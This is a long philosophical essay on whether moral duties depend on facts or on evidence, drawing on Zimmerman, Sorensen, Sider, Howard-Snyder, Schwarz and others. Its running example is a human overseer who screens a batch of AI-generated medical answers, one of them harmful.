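When a conscientious person looks into something before acting, she usually says she is trying to find out what she ought to do. A review of Zimmerman's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that he cannot accept this description, because on his view new evidence changes her duty rather than revealing one she already had. Even thinking harder can change it. Someone who must choose at once between a risky act and a safe one may conclude that she ought to take the safe one. After another moment's thought, she realises that disaster is very unlikely and that the risky act is more likely to do good. She would ordinarily say that her first judgement was mistaken, but Zimmerman must say that it was correct and that her duty has since changed.

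Zimmerman can still explain why people ought to investigate. Without more information, the rescuers can expect to save ninety miners, and a telephone call that located the shaft would let them save a hundred. If they have time to make the call, their present evidence favours making it. The reviewer grants this but objects to Zimmerman's account of what investigators want to know. Someone who wanted only to learn her present duty in his sense would never need new evidence. She could set aside her unjustified beliefs and work out what the rest support, but no conscientious person would stop there if she could easily learn more.

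The prospectivist view also has an odd consequence for advice, according to the review. An adviser whom people have good reason to believe apparently cannot give a wrong answer about what they ought to do. Suppose the engineer is treacherous and knows that the miners are in shaft A, but tells the rescuers, "You ought to close the second gate." They have every reason to trust her, so their evidence now favours the second gate, and on the prospectivist view they ought to close it. Her statement about their duty was therefore true, even though all hundred miners drown. If she had said that they ought to close the first gate, that would have been true as well.

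Kiesewetter accepts that advice can make itself true, but he explains why we should want honest advice anyway. People who deliberate want to reach a true conclusion about what they ought to do, but they also care about the things at stake, such as the miners' lives, and better information helps them protect those things. He compares this with belief. Someone who wants to believe the truth about a coin that has landed, but has not seen it, ought not to believe either that it landed heads or that it landed tails, although one of those beliefs would be true. Truth is her ideal, but it does not directly settle what she ought to believe. On this view, the treacherous engineer's offence was to deceive the rescuers about where the miners were and so cause the miners' deaths.

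This seems a good explanation of why an overseer would ask a specialist to look at an answer. She wants the patient to be safe, and wouldn't care that an adviser can make claims about her duty true. The explanation works less well for someone who searches her old letters to see whether she promised to do something. If she finds the promise, she will naturally say she has been obligated for months. Kiesewetter can account for part of this by tying a future duty to the evidence she would have if she searched as she ought to. But the promise seems to have bound her even if she had no reason to search, because somebody else was entitled to have her keep it.

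### Whether the injured patient had a claim

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines lending a book to someone who promises to return it and then forgets the loan. Surely the lender still has a right to the book. But Zimmerman holds that one person has a right against another only if the other has a corresponding obligation, so for him the lender's right depends on what the borrower's justified beliefs still support. A defendant's right to an acquittal is uncertain in the same way. If his lawyer has proved his innocence but a biased jury misjudges the evidence, Zimmerman has to ask which verdict the jurors' beliefs would support without the irrational ones. Most people would think it obvious, without asking this, that the defendant has a right to be acquitted.

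Suppose the patient injured by answer 62 suffered the milder injury, so that the overseer's evidence favoured passing all hundred answers. Objectivists can say that the patient had a claim on the overseer to block the answer, much as the owner of Graham's jacket had a claim on the man who innocently walked off with it. Zimmerman replaces rights against harm with rights against the risk of harm. On this view, if the risk was acceptably low, the injured patient had no such right. If the injury was grave enough for the evidence to favour blocking everything, all hundred patients had the right, and an overseer who passed the batch infringed the rights of the ninety-nine she helped as well as those of the one she injured.

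Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, agrees that people have rights against risk but argues that they also have rights against harm. In one example, Sam reads his flatmate Rayan's diary after her identical twin, whom he has never heard of, impersonates her and gives him permission. Sam has invaded Rayan's privacy without showing her any disrespect. In another, Fang falls ill abroad and cannot make the doctor understand that she is fatally allergic to penicillin. All the doctor's evidence supports giving it to her, so if her right to good treatment depended on that evidence, she would have a right to the drug that will kill her. Bruno adds that the two kinds of right call for different remedies. Someone who takes an unacceptable risk with another person owes her an apology even if no harm results, while someone who harms her owes her compensation.

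Bruno defends the prospectivist view of what people ought to do, although these examples seem to support objectivism. He sets out three claims that prospectivists cannot accept together. The first is that everyone has certain rights, such as a right to privacy, whatever other people know. The second is that a right against someone always comes with an obligation for that person. The third is that an obligation always gives whoever has it some reason to comply. Sam's case shows the conflict, because he had no access to any fact that would have given him a reason to leave the diary alone. Bruno gives up the third claim and concludes that Sam infringed an obligation to Rayan without doing anything he ought not to have done.

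In the clinic, this means the overseer owed it to the patient to block number 62 and yet ought to have passed it with the rest. These claims are compatible because "obligation" here refers to what she owed the patient, while "ought" refers to what she should have decided. What a person owes can differ from what he ought to do even when nobody is ignorant of the facts. A freezing hiker may break into a locked cabin to save his life, although he infringes the owner's right and must pay for the door. Bruno extends this distinction to cases of ignorance. Rights would still matter, because a patient who learned of the danger in time could demand that the overseer stop the answer, and the demand would give the overseer new evidence. Once the overseer knew what had happened, she would owe the patient an explanation and perhaps compensation.

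Bruno admits that an obligation that gives nobody any reason to fulfil it departs greatly from the usual idea of obligation. Objectivists can keep the usual idea. But the cabin example shows that a right against someone does not by itself determine what he ought to do. The argument from rights is a good reason to think that what we owe other people depends partly on facts we may not know. Objectivists need a further argument to show that the same facts settle what the overseer ought to decide.

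### Could objectivism guide anyone?

Some critics think no further argument could succeed, and return to the complaint that objectivism gives no guidance to people who lack the facts. Graham answers this complaint with the case of the selfish woman and also with that of Lopez, who can press a button that has an even chance of doing more good than leaving it alone and otherwise does nothing. If Lopez believes she ought to do whatever will in fact do the most good, she will press it, since she has nothing to lose.

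Fox makes a much more ambitious claim. He assumes only that people can *sometimes* be guided by a moral theory, and he argues that nobody ever could be if objectivism were true. His conclusion applies even to an overseer who knows exactly which answer is harmful. In outline, the argument is this:

1. A theory correctly guides someone only if she believes that she has a decisive reason to act, and believes this for the reason that the theory gives.
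2. If objectivism is true of action, it is also true of belief, so that a person may believe something if and only if it is true.
3. In that case, the only reason to believe a moral claim is that it is true.
4. Nobody can believe a moral claim for that reason.
5. So if objectivism is true, no theory can correctly guide anyone.

Line 1 is meant to exclude people who reach the right verdict by the wrong route. Someone who repays a loan because God commands us to keep promises is not following Kant, even if Kant would also have told her to repay it. For line 3, Fox argues that a reason must be able to affect what we may believe. If only true beliefs are permissible, no evidence for a falsehood, however strong, can make it permissible to believe. For line 4, he compares a person who is certain that killing for fun is wrong with one who is certain that it is permissible. Each may simply find the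 claim self-evident. The second person's belief is false, so its truth cannot be his reason for holding it, and Fox infers that truth is not the first person's reason either.

Whiting, in *Guided by the Truth*, takes no side on objectivism but rejects line 3. The fact that the streets are wet is a good reason to believe that it is raining, even if only the rain itself makes the belief permissible. The wet streets count in favour of the belief, and people reason well when they start from them. Fox also holds that we must be able to weigh reasons against one another, and nobody wondering whether it is raining can sensibly weigh "it is raining" against "the streets are wet". Whiting replies that this test excludes too much. The fact that a pill will save Sherman's life is a reason to give it to him, and so is the fact that it will save a person's life, but weighing them separately would count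 the same thing twice.

Whiting's reply seems right. Suppose the overseer reads in a fault log that the system garbled a dosage in answer 62. The log entry is an excellent reason for her to believe that she ought to block the answer, even though the entry doesn't make the answer harmful. Objectivists can accept this, and Fox's argument fails without line 3.

Errol Lord relies on a stronger premise, that a person ought to do something only if she is able to do it for the right reasons. An overseer who can't recognise the harm in number 62 can't block it *because* it is harmful. Way and Whiting answer that the premise can be read in more than one way, and that it either doesn't support prospectivism or is itself unsupported. The overseer at the clinic has the general ability to block answers because they are harmful, and she does so whenever she spots one. If the premise requires only that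 ability, it is compatible with a duty to block number 62. If it requires her to be able to do so with the evidence she has today, objectivists will ask why they should accept it.

Kiesewetter's simpler objection is that objectivism guides people badly. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do, so rescuers who believe they ought not to close the third gate will risk a hundred lives on a guess. Graham can reply as he does about Jill's drugs.

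### What an auditor may mean

A month after the overseer approved the clinic's batch, an auditor reviews the records and finds that answer 62 gave dangerous advice. He writes beside it, "This should have been blocked." His note sounds like the supervisor's remark, but it comes too late to block the answer.

The auditor writes too late to improve the evidence the overseer had that morning, whereas the supervisor spoke while the overseer could still use what she heard. Kiesewetter holds that what someone ought to have done depends on her evidence at the time, so his view cannot make the auditor's statement true in the way it made the supervisor's true. The argument from inquiry fits the auditor better, because he has clearly discovered something about the past without changing anybody's duty. But he may have discovered only that the answer was harmful. Whether he has also discovered a duty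 depends on what he means by his statement.

If the auditor means that the overseer breached her duty, whether prospectivists can agree depends on the size of the injury. If the injury is grave, her evidence favoured blocking the whole batch, so prospectivists will agree that she breached a duty by passing it. But they will add that the auditor should write the same remark beside the other ninety-nine answers, even though those turned out to be harmless. If the injury is a tenth as bad, her evidence favoured passing everything, and only an objectivist can say that she acted wrongly. So an auditor who marks only number 62, and means to report a breach, is judging her by the facts.

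He may simply regret that the answer reached the patient, in which case a power cut that stopped it would have done just as well as the overseer. His sentence can be read this way because it doesn't mention who should have blocked the answer. Both sides of the dispute can share that regret, and the clinic can act on it by compensating the patient without accusing the overseer of anything.

Mason says such remarks can also help people learn from a mistake. Jill might find out later that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, and say that the right thing would have been to prescribe that drug. She would say this to prepare for her next patient. The auditor can offer a similar lesson if he can name something an overseer could look for, such as a dose given in the wrong units. If he picked out number 62 only because the patient went to hospital, he cannot tell the next overseer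 which answer to block, although he can tell the clinic that it needs a better test.

A clinic that counts the answers its overseers "should have blocked" ought to ask its auditors which of these they meant. Only a breach of duty could justify a reprimand, and even an objectivist would not reprimand an overseer who had no way of knowing that an answer should have been blocked.

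## Can there be a duty that its bearer cannot know about?

If someone accused the clinic's overseer of letting answer 62 through, she would probably say that she had no way of knowing it was harmful. Most people would accept this. Some might conclude that she failed in a duty but is not to blame. Others might conclude that she never had a duty to block that answer, because nobody can have a duty she cannot know about. This last claim is the access principle, line 1 of the argument on the overseer's behalf.

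### How the principle entered the debate

H. A. Prichard made an early argument of this kind in his lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact". *H. A. Prichard's Moral Epistemology* (1988), a dissertation that defends a view based on the lecture, traces the argument to two claims. The first is that people sometimes know what they ought to do. The second is that they could never know this if duties depended on the facts, because nobody can be certain of all the relevant facts. Prichard concluded that a person's duties depend on her thoughts about her situation.

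Objectivists can reply that knowledge doesn't require certainty. An overseer who reads in a fault log that an answer garbles a dose knows that she ought to block the answer, even though logs are occasionally wrong. Prichard's argument also assumes only that people know some of their duties, whereas the access principle says that they can know all of them.

Utilitarians have particular reason to worry about the access principle. Eggleston explains that act utilitarians count an act as right exactly when nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more overall well-being (*Act utilitarianism*, 2014). Well-being counts however far in the future it lies. Plato's dialogues still please some students and annoy others, so the moral value of his writing them is still changing after more than two thousand years. If he had a duty to write them that depended on all these effects, he could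 not have known about it. Eggleston notes that a utilitarian can avoid this result by counting only the effects a person could reasonably have expected.

Roy Sorensen's *Unknowable Obligations* (1995) opens with a starker example. You face two buttons, one that will save the city of Greensboro and one that will destroy it. If you do nothing, the city will be destroyed anyway. You cannot find out which button is which. Sorensen says that you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city, then asks whether you have an *obligation* to push it.

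This case differs from those of the three drugs and the miners because it has no safe option. Each button has an even chance of saving the city, so prospectivists will say that you ought to push either one. On their view, you have done your duty even if you push the wrong one and Greensboro is destroyed. Objectivists will say that you had a duty to push the correct button, say the left one. Zimmerman's argument about conscientious people doesn't help here, since you can pick a button without believing that your choice is wrong. The only remaining dispute is whether you can have a duty that you could not have identified. An overseer would be in the same position if a patient would die without immediate dosing instructions and the overseer had to choose between two, one correct and one lethal, without knowing which was which.

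Sorensen's answer to his first question doesn't settle his second. When we say that you ought to push the left button, we may not mean that you have an obligation to push it. We tell a gambler that he ought to have backed the winning horse without thinking that he had an obligation to. Spelman noticed something similar about Jill, who might say that she should have given John the cure without admitting that she had violated an obligation.

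### What "I couldn't have known" excuses

In a reply to Sorensen, Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends the access principle, although he is not sure that it is true. He thinks it gets much of its appeal from the excuse people offer when they could not have known better. Suppose you push the wrong button and destroy Greensboro. The reasoning then goes:

1. You had no way of knowing that it was the wrong button, so you have a good excuse.
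2. If you have a good excuse, you did nothing wrong.
3. If you did nothing wrong, you had no obligation to leave that button alone.

Objectivists will reject the claim that a good excuse shows you did nothing wrong. They can explain the excuse with a weaker principle, which Sider states separately, that an act is blameworthy only if the agent could have known that it would be blameworthy. If this is true, you don't deserve blame for pushing the wrong button, which is enough to explain why people accept your excuse. Objectivists may still think that you had an obligation to push the other one.

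The excuse "I couldn't have known" therefore gives no special support to the access principle. It may even count against the principle, because we don't usually excuse people for acts that weren't wrong. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, answers a similar objection about people who are unable to keep an appointment. Critics say that their inability is an excuse, and that an excuse presupposes wrongdoing. Vranas replies that the inability is a justification, so they did nothing wrong in missing the appointment. Defenders of the access principle could say the same about ignorance, but they would need an argument for it, and could no longer rely on people accepting ignorance as an excuse.

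Sider thinks that something like the principle about blame is true, but he is undecided about the access principle because he is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy. If every wrong act were blameworthy, it would be hard to accept the principle about blame without also accepting the access principle. Graham's example of a man who innocently leaves with somebody else's jacket seems to show that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, although a defender of the access principle will deny that the man did anything wrong.

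The weaker principle also sets a sensible limit on the excuse. An overseer who reads the whole batch carefully and passes number 62 could not have known that she was doing anything blameworthy. If she approves the batch without opening it, she still has no way to tell that number 62 is harmful. But she can easily know that approving unread medical advice is blameworthy, so her ignorance about number 62 doesn't excuse her for doing it.

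### Must the facts behind a duty be knowable too?

Sorensen objects that the access principle implies that people can know too much. If my obligations must be knowable, he says, then the background facts they require must be knowable too. God's existence would be a crucial background fact for anyone working out her obligations, so the access principle would imply that every human being could know whether God exists.

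Sider replies that this depends on what counts as a background fact. If it means a fact that grounds the obligation, as making a promise grounds the duty to keep it, then God's existence matters only on a theory that derives duties from God's commands or gives God some other important role. A defender of the access principle need not hold such a theory. But the same worry arises about theories that make duties depend on effects in the distant future or on what other people privately think. Sider answers that anyone inclined to accept the access principle will reject these theories too and look for the basis of duty in something like the agent's motives and beliefs.

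This is a fair defence of the access principle, but it makes the principle a poor premise to use against an objectivist. She thinks that duties depend on facts that may be out of reach. Under the access principle they don't, so an argument about overseers that starts from it assumes that her view is false.

Sorensen's argument can also be read more broadly, so that a background fact is anything that has to be true for the obligation to exist. Suppose the overseer has read in the fault log that answer 62 garbles a dose. The argument might then run:

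1. She ought to block answer 62.
2. If the access principle is true, she can know that she ought to block it.
3. She ought to block it only if it is false that God's commands settle all duties and that God has told her to pass it. So if she can know that she ought to block it, she can know that this is false.
4. She cannot know that this is false.
5. So the access principle is false.

Sider points out that sceptics use the same pattern of reasoning to argue that we know almost nothing. When he gave his comments in Greensboro, he took himself to know that he was there, even though he could not prove that he wasn't a brain in a vat in Rochester. He doesn't claim to have found the flaw in the sceptics' reasoning, but he thinks there must be one, and that Sorensen's supporters need to show why it doesn't undermine their argument too. That seems reasonable. An overseer with the fault log in front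 of her knows what she ought to do, regardless of what she can prove about God.

### Borderline duties

Sorensen's argument from indeterminacy is closer to an overseer's daily work. Suppose the clinic tells her to hold any answer that is "likely to alarm" a patient, and one answer is a borderline case. It is then indeterminate whether she is obliged to hold it. Sorensen argues that nobody can know that they have an obligation if it is indeterminate whether they have it. Under the access principle, all obligations are knowable, so she has no obligation to hold the answer. But that is a definite verdict, and the case was supposed to be borderline. The access principle would therefore rule out vague obligations, which is hard to believe, since people often make vague promises.

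According to Sider, the mistake is to infer "she cannot know that she is obliged" from "it is indeterminate whether she is obliged". The inference presumably relies on the fact that people can know only what is true. But the indeterminacy implies only that the claim that she is obliged isn't *definitely* true, not that it is untrue. So it may also be indeterminate whether she can know that she is obliged, and the case then remains borderline under the access principle.

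Sorensen also argues, more briefly, that all obligations are knowable, no indeterminate obligation is knowable, and therefore no indeterminate obligation is an obligation. Sider answers that this conclusion is harmless because it means that whatever is obligatory is definitely obligatory, which still allows for acts that are neither definitely obligatory nor definitely not obligatory.

These replies depend on how vagueness works. Some philosophers, including Sorensen in other writings, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, the answer either is or isn't likely to alarm the patient, and if it falls just inside the boundary, the overseer has a duty to hold it but could never know that she does. This would refute the access principle, but only for people who accept this controversial theory.

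Objectivists should also be careful about siding with Sorensen. As Sider observes, many of his arguments seem to work just as well against the principle about blame, and the argument from indeterminacy counts equally against both. An objectivist who used it to reject the access principle would lose her own explanation of why "I couldn't have known" is an excuse.

### Whether "can" already means "knows enough to"

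The access principle might get better support from the widely accepted principle that "ought" implies "can". Scheall and Crutchfield (2025), in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, argue that what a person can do depends on what she knows of and knows how to do. Someone planning a journey compares trains and flights but never considers teleporting, because she has no idea how to do it. Her knowledge has determined her options before she starts to weigh them, morally or otherwise. Scheall and Crutchfield conclude that "ought implies can" amounts to "ought implies knows enough to".

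On their account, a person has an unconditional duty to bring something about only if she knows enough to do it without relying on luck. If she knows nothing about how to bring it about, it is an error to say she has that duty. If she knows something but not enough, the claim is "misplaced" to the extent that she would need luck to succeed. They apply this to a doctor who must decide for an incapacitated patient. A common rule in medical ethics is that she should do what is in the patient's interests or what he would have chosen. But even a morally perfect doctor cannot deliberately do this if she has no idea what his interests are or what he would have chosen. Policymakers who are told to serve their constituents' interests are in a similar position. They often have only a vague idea of what those interests are, and seldom control enough of society to advance them reliably.

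Scheall and Crutchfield do not object to duties that include the right condition. For example, a clinic could tell its overseer, "To the extent that you can tell which answers are harmful, you ought to block them." This would be true no matter how little she could tell.

Their claim that what a person can do depends on what she knows is less surprising than it sounds, because they define knowledge to include talents, capacities and abilities as well as knowledge of facts. Vranas uses the words in a more ordinary way. For him, being able to do something requires skills, physical capacities and knowledge, together with an opportunity to use them. A person must know *how* to do it, but she need not know *that* she can. For example, she may be able to beat a chess opponent she wrongly thinks is too strong for her.

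Neither account directly supports the access principle, because knowing enough to do something is different from knowing that one ought to do it. A new overseer may know how to hold an answer for a specialist without having heard that the clinic requires it for questions about children. The access principle concerns whether she already has that duty, and her ability to hold the answer doesn't settle this.

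Scheall and Crutchfield's account also excuses the clinic's overseer less than it first appears to, since she could still have an unconditional duty to prevent the injury. She would need a lucky guess to block number 62 and pass the other ninety-nine answers, so an unconditional demand that she do this is misplaced. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, likewise treats this kind of ignorance as an inability. But the overseer needs no luck to keep the dangerous advice from reaching a patient, because she knows that blocking the whole batch will do it.

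### How people attribute duties to the ignorant

Scheall and Crutchfield also appeal to experiments. In a study they published with three colleagues in 2023, participants lacked some of the relevant information when they responded to versions of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to sacrifice someone to save a larger number from a runaway trolley. The amount and kind of information participants lacked about each option affected their choices more than any other factor.

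That study concerned what people chose for themselves. In later experiments, which Scheall and Crutchfield cite from an unpublished manuscript, participants judged other people's duties. When told what a decision-maker didn't know, they tended not to attribute duties to him that they readily attributed to better-informed people. In another series of experiments, participants judged whether decision-makers "ought to know" a basic fact, such as that George Washington was the first US president, or a simple rule of conduct, such as not farting at the dinner table. Some of the decision-makers could learn these things and others could not. Participants tended not to say that someone ought to know something he was unable to learn.

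The 2025 article summarises these results without giving sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how strong they are. They may also reflect judgments about blame rather than duty. A participant who declines to say that an ignorant man ought to have acted may mean only that nobody should blame him, which the weaker of Sider's principles would explain. Researchers could separate the two judgments by asking participants whether the man did wrong and then whether he deserves blame.

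Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), by contrast, conclude from their experiments that "ought" does not entail "can" by its meaning. If it did, they reason, competent speakers who know that a person can't do something should deny that she ought to do it, just as anyone who knows that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. This doesn't refute Scheall and Crutchfield, who allow for a looser connection between the words. But surveys of how people talk have not shown that ignorance cancels a duty.

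### No duty to block is not a duty to release

Even if the overseer has no duty to block the harmful answers, it doesn't follow that she ought to let them through, or that the clinic should treat them as approved. As Scheall and Crutchfield explain, if "ought" implies "can", then a person who cannot do something has no duty to do it, but that doesn't give her a duty *not* to do it. For example, a doctor who doesn't know enough to serve a patient's interests has no unconditional duty to serve them, but she has no duty to work against them either.

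It is less clear whether the overseer would be permitted to let the answers through. Sorensen, quoted in Bondar's *Access and Unknowable Obligations* (2022), assumes that a person who is not obliged to do something is permitted not to do it. On this assumption, the overseer may refrain from blocking answer 62. But she could do that by holding it for a specialist, so permission not to block an answer isn't yet permission to send it to a patient. Vranas rejects even Sorensen's assumption in some cases. He imagines a pyromaniac who cannot stop herself from setting fires during a fit. In his view, she has no obligation to refrain, but she isn't permitted to set fires either, because no reasons for or against setting them apply to her during the fit.

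If the overseer has no duty to block the harmful answer because she can't tell which one it is, then she also has no duty to pass the harmless ones, because she can't identify them either. The access principle therefore doesn't support a clinic's policy of sending every answer its overseer doesn't object to. The clinic needs another justification for that policy, such as evidence that the answers do more good than harm.

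### How much knowledge a duty requires

"Can know" covers several different requirements, some of which Sider mentions as possible amendments to his principles. Under each, a different condition would have to hold before the overseer could have a duty to block answer 62.

| Requirement for a duty to block answer 62 | How the overseer could meet it |
|---|---|
| She can know the facts that make it her duty | She can read in the fault log that the answer garbles a dose |
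| She can know that it is her duty | A supervisor she rightly trusts can tell her to block it, without giving a reason |
| She has good reason to believe that it is her duty | A test that is usually right has flagged the answer |
| She could have found out that it was her duty | She had time to run the test this morning, but the test is no longer available |

The requirement to know the facts is too strong. Sider credits Fred Feldman with the observation that a person can know she has a duty without knowing what makes it one. She may have learned from experience that certain kinds of act are obligatory, or she may rely on a trustworthy adviser. The argument on the overseer's behalf therefore works only if she has no other way to learn of her duty. She has none in the clinic as first described, where nobody can tell the answers apart. Sider notes that the same is true in Sorensen's case, where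 you could learn which button to push only from the facts about the buttons. But an overseer with well-informed colleagues could learn of her duty from them.

Line 1 of the argument, the access principle proper, requires only that she can know about the duty itself. Some objections to it are weaker than they look. Bondar imagines an "epistemological Robinson", who cannot know that he has any moral obligations, and finds it highly implausible that he therefore has none. But Scheall and Crutchfield describe an eight-year-old who snatches a toy from her infant brother and tells him that he should share. The infant can't know of any duty to share, and surely he doesn't have one. Howard-Snyder is willing to accept that, in rare cases, there is nothing a person ought to do if she cannot know what she ought to do, much as if she were physically incapacitated.

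Requiring knowledge would also make an overseer's duty to block harmful answers too narrow. Suppose that ninety-nine of the hundred answers are harmful and one is safe. The overseer has excellent reason to believe that number 7 is harmful, but many philosophers would deny that she knows it, just as they deny that someone knows her lottery ticket has lost before the draw. If the duty required her to know which answers were harmful, she would have no duty to block number 7, or any other answer in a batch that is almost entirely dangerous.

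Requiring good reason to believe avoids this result, and of the four requirements it is the most defensible as a condition on duty. Prospectivists already hold something close to it, though even they may hesitate if a person can fail to see what her evidence favours. Objectivists need not accept it as a condition on duty, but they can use it to decide when people deserve blame. Sider suggests it as a possible improvement to his principle about blame.

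Replacing "can know" with "could have found out" in the access principle would stop people from shedding a duty by destroying the evidence for it, as someone might by burning a will unread. Sider warns against this change because it would also bind people who lost their chance to find out through no fault of their own. An overseer might reasonably plan to read the fault log after lunch, but a server failure deletes it at noon. She could have learned about number 62 in the morning, but it would be harsh to say that she still has a duty to pick it out in the afternoon. The better test for blame, which Sider also suggests, is whether her ignorance is her own fault. Howard-Snyder agrees that ignorance does not excuse people who are at fault for it.

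These distinctions make it hard to use the access principle to relieve the overseer of her duties. Its natural supporters think that duties depend on something within the agent's reach, such as her evidence. But the overseer knows her evidence, so she can work out whether it favours blocking the whole batch. If it does, she can know that she ought to block number 62 without knowing that it is the harmful one. If it favours passing the batch, she has no duty to block number 62, but that is because the risk is acceptable, not because she cannot identify the harmful answer.

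## Can an overseer block an output she cannot recognise as harmful?

The argument on the overseer's behalf doesn't have to rely on the controversial access principle. If ignorance sometimes makes people unable to act, the more widely accepted principle that "ought" implies "can" may be enough:

1. A person has a duty to do something only if she can do it.
2. The clinic's overseer cannot block the harmful answer, because she doesn't know which one it is.
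3. So she has no duty to block it.

Line 2 sounds strange at first, because every answer has a block button beside it. Howard-Snyder started a long debate by using a similar claim to argue against objective consequentialism, the objectivist theory that a person ought to do whichever available act will in fact have the best consequences.

### The chess game and the safe

Howard-Snyder imagines that something important, such as your career, depends on her beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She tries and loses. Nothing physically prevented her from making a series of moves that would have beaten him, yet most people would say that she couldn't beat him. She thinks that producing the best consequences is usually even harder, because it is harder to work out which series of choices would do it. If so, objective consequentialism requires people to do what they cannot do.

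Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, replies with a simpler case. You are in front of a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. You can dial any ten-digit number, so you can dial this one, but you don't know it is the combination. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, adds that you have only one attempt, so you can't find the number by trial and error. A random guess would have a one in ten billion chance of opening the safe.

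The overseer has much better odds but the same kind of problem. If she blocks just one of the hundred answers, chosen at random, she has a one in a hundred chance of blocking number 62.

### How ignorance might remove an ability

People often do one thing by doing another, as when someone lights a room by flipping a switch. Andrić describes the chess game as a chain of such acts. By moving her hand, Howard-Snyder would play the opening move e2–e4 and the right moves after it. By playing those moves she would beat Karpov, and by beating him she would produce the best consequences. She can move her hand and play the moves, but she doesn't know that playing them is a way to beat Karpov. This ignorance is supposed to make her unable to beat him or to produce the best consequences.

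The overseer's chain is shorter. She would block answer 62 by pressing a button, and she would block the harmful answer by blocking answer 62. She knows that the button blocks answer 62, but she doesn't know that answer 62 is the harmful one.

It still isn't obvious why missing a link should make someone *unable* to act. One suggestion is that people can do only what they know how to do. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. On this view, a novice who doesn't know which moves would beat Karpov doesn't know how to beat him, so if the suggestion is right, she can't beat him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) notes that Stanley and Williamson themselves reject the claim that people can do only what they know how to do, so someone who accepts their view of know-how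 needs a separate argument for that claim.

Howard-Snyder instead holds that a person can do something only if she would be very likely to succeed if she tried. Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most tennis players, although he didn't manage it every time. Her reason is that telling someone she ought to do something makes her responsible for doing it, which is fair only if it is up to her whether she does it. A novice who tries to beat Karpov will almost certainly fail, as will someone who tries to open the safe, or an overseer who tries to block only the harmful answer.

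The condition is harder to apply to an overseer who can recognise some harmful answers. Suppose she catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, and that her mistakes are independent. With one harmful answer in a batch of a hundred, her chance of getting every decision right is 0.95 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 35 percent. By Howard-Snyder's standard, she can't sort the batch perfectly, but she can catch the harmful answer, since she does so 95 percent of the time. Whether she meets the condition therefore depends on how demanding the task is.

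Howard-Snyder also states the condition less strictly. Andrew Cortens objected that her argument would apply to people who don't know which moral theory is true, and imply that they have no duty to do what they ought to do. She answered that an earnest attempt to act rightly almost always makes success more likely, and that a person is able to do something if trying would "significantly increase the likelihood" of doing it. On this looser standard, the skilled overseer may well count as able to sort the batch perfectly, because her skill raises her chance of success from 1 percent, the chance with a random pick, to 35 percent. Trying doesn't raise the chance for the overseer who can't tell the answers apart.

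### Whether you can open the safe after all

Carlson's first objection is that you *can* open the safe, because you can dial 448-961-5237 and doing so would open it. He points out that this is compatible with another condition about trying, which is that you can do something only if you would succeed in trying to do it under some description. You would fail if you tried to "open the safe" but succeed if you tried to "dial 448-961-5237", and many philosophers think these describe the same act. By this standard, the overseer can block the harmful answer because she can block number 62.

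Andrić rejects the objection because it gives people abilities that nobody thinks they have. In an example he borrows from Eric Wiland, you can type any series of letters, so by Carlson's standard you can write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If you could write it, ordinary morality would surely require you to. It doesn't, so you can't write the article.

"Can" may have two senses here, as Schwarz (2020) argues in *Ability and possibility*. Suppose Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata, which is Eddie's favourite piece, but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite. In one sense, Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece, because he can do something that would amount to playing it. Schwarz calls this an "effective" ability. In another sense he can't, because he doesn't know which piece to play. Schwarz calls the ability Charley lacks "transparent". In a later blog post, *Ability, control,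 and chance*, Schwarz accepts that he can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen in the effective sense, since he only has to move the pieces in a certain way.

Logicians draw a similar distinction. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, describe a person who must pick one card from a face-down deck. She has the "causal" ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because she can pick any card, but she lacks the "epistemic" ability, which requires an available act that she knows will produce the queen. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, in *Ability and knowledge*, add that people can know they are able to guarantee a result without knowing how. The overseer knows that she could block the one harmful answer and leave the other ninety-nine, but she doesn't know which answer is harmful.

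Schwarz thinks a duty requires the transparent kind of ability, because people use "ought" to give advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, someone who knew the combination could sensibly tell you to dial 448-961-5237. Telling you only to open the safe would be pointless, because you wouldn't know how. It would be just as pointless for a supervisor to tell the overseer to block the harmful answer and pass the rest without saying which one is harmful.

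Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the more generous view that anyone who does something is able to do it, whether or not she controls the result. On this view, an overseer who guessed correctly and blocked only number 62 was able to do so. This may be right about the word "able", but it doesn't much help an overseer decide what she ought to do, because she would learn that she had the ability only after using it.

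Schwarz's account doesn't excuse people who merely *believe* that they can't act. He imagines Dotty in a room whose only door she wrongly thinks is locked. She can leave, because she knows what she would have to do if leaving were possible. Now suppose there are three doors, only one is unlocked, and trying either of the others would lock it. Dotty doesn't know which door is unlocked, so she could get out only by luck. The clinic's overseer is in a similar position, because she can't recognise the harmful output. Like Dotty with one door, a colleague who wrongly thinks his block button is broken knows what he would have to do, so he can't claim that he was unable to block anything.

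### What objectivists require

Carlson has another objection, which applies even if you can't open the safe in the sense that matters. He says "you ought to produce the best consequences" is ambiguous. It may mean that you ought to perform some particular act, which would in fact have the best consequences. Dialling 448-961-5237 is such an act, and you can do it. Or it may mean that you ought to perform an act of the general kind "producing the best consequences", which you may be unable to do. Carlson thinks objective consequentialists are committed only to the claim about the particular act.

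According to Andrić, Howard-Snyder answers in her *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) that if the theory requires a chess novice to do whatever produces the best consequences, she still doesn't know how to obey it. If it instead requires only that she play e2–e4 and the moves after it, it avoids that problem but becomes an enormous list of unrelated duties. One person must play certain chess moves, another must check his email, and someone else must take two steps to the left.

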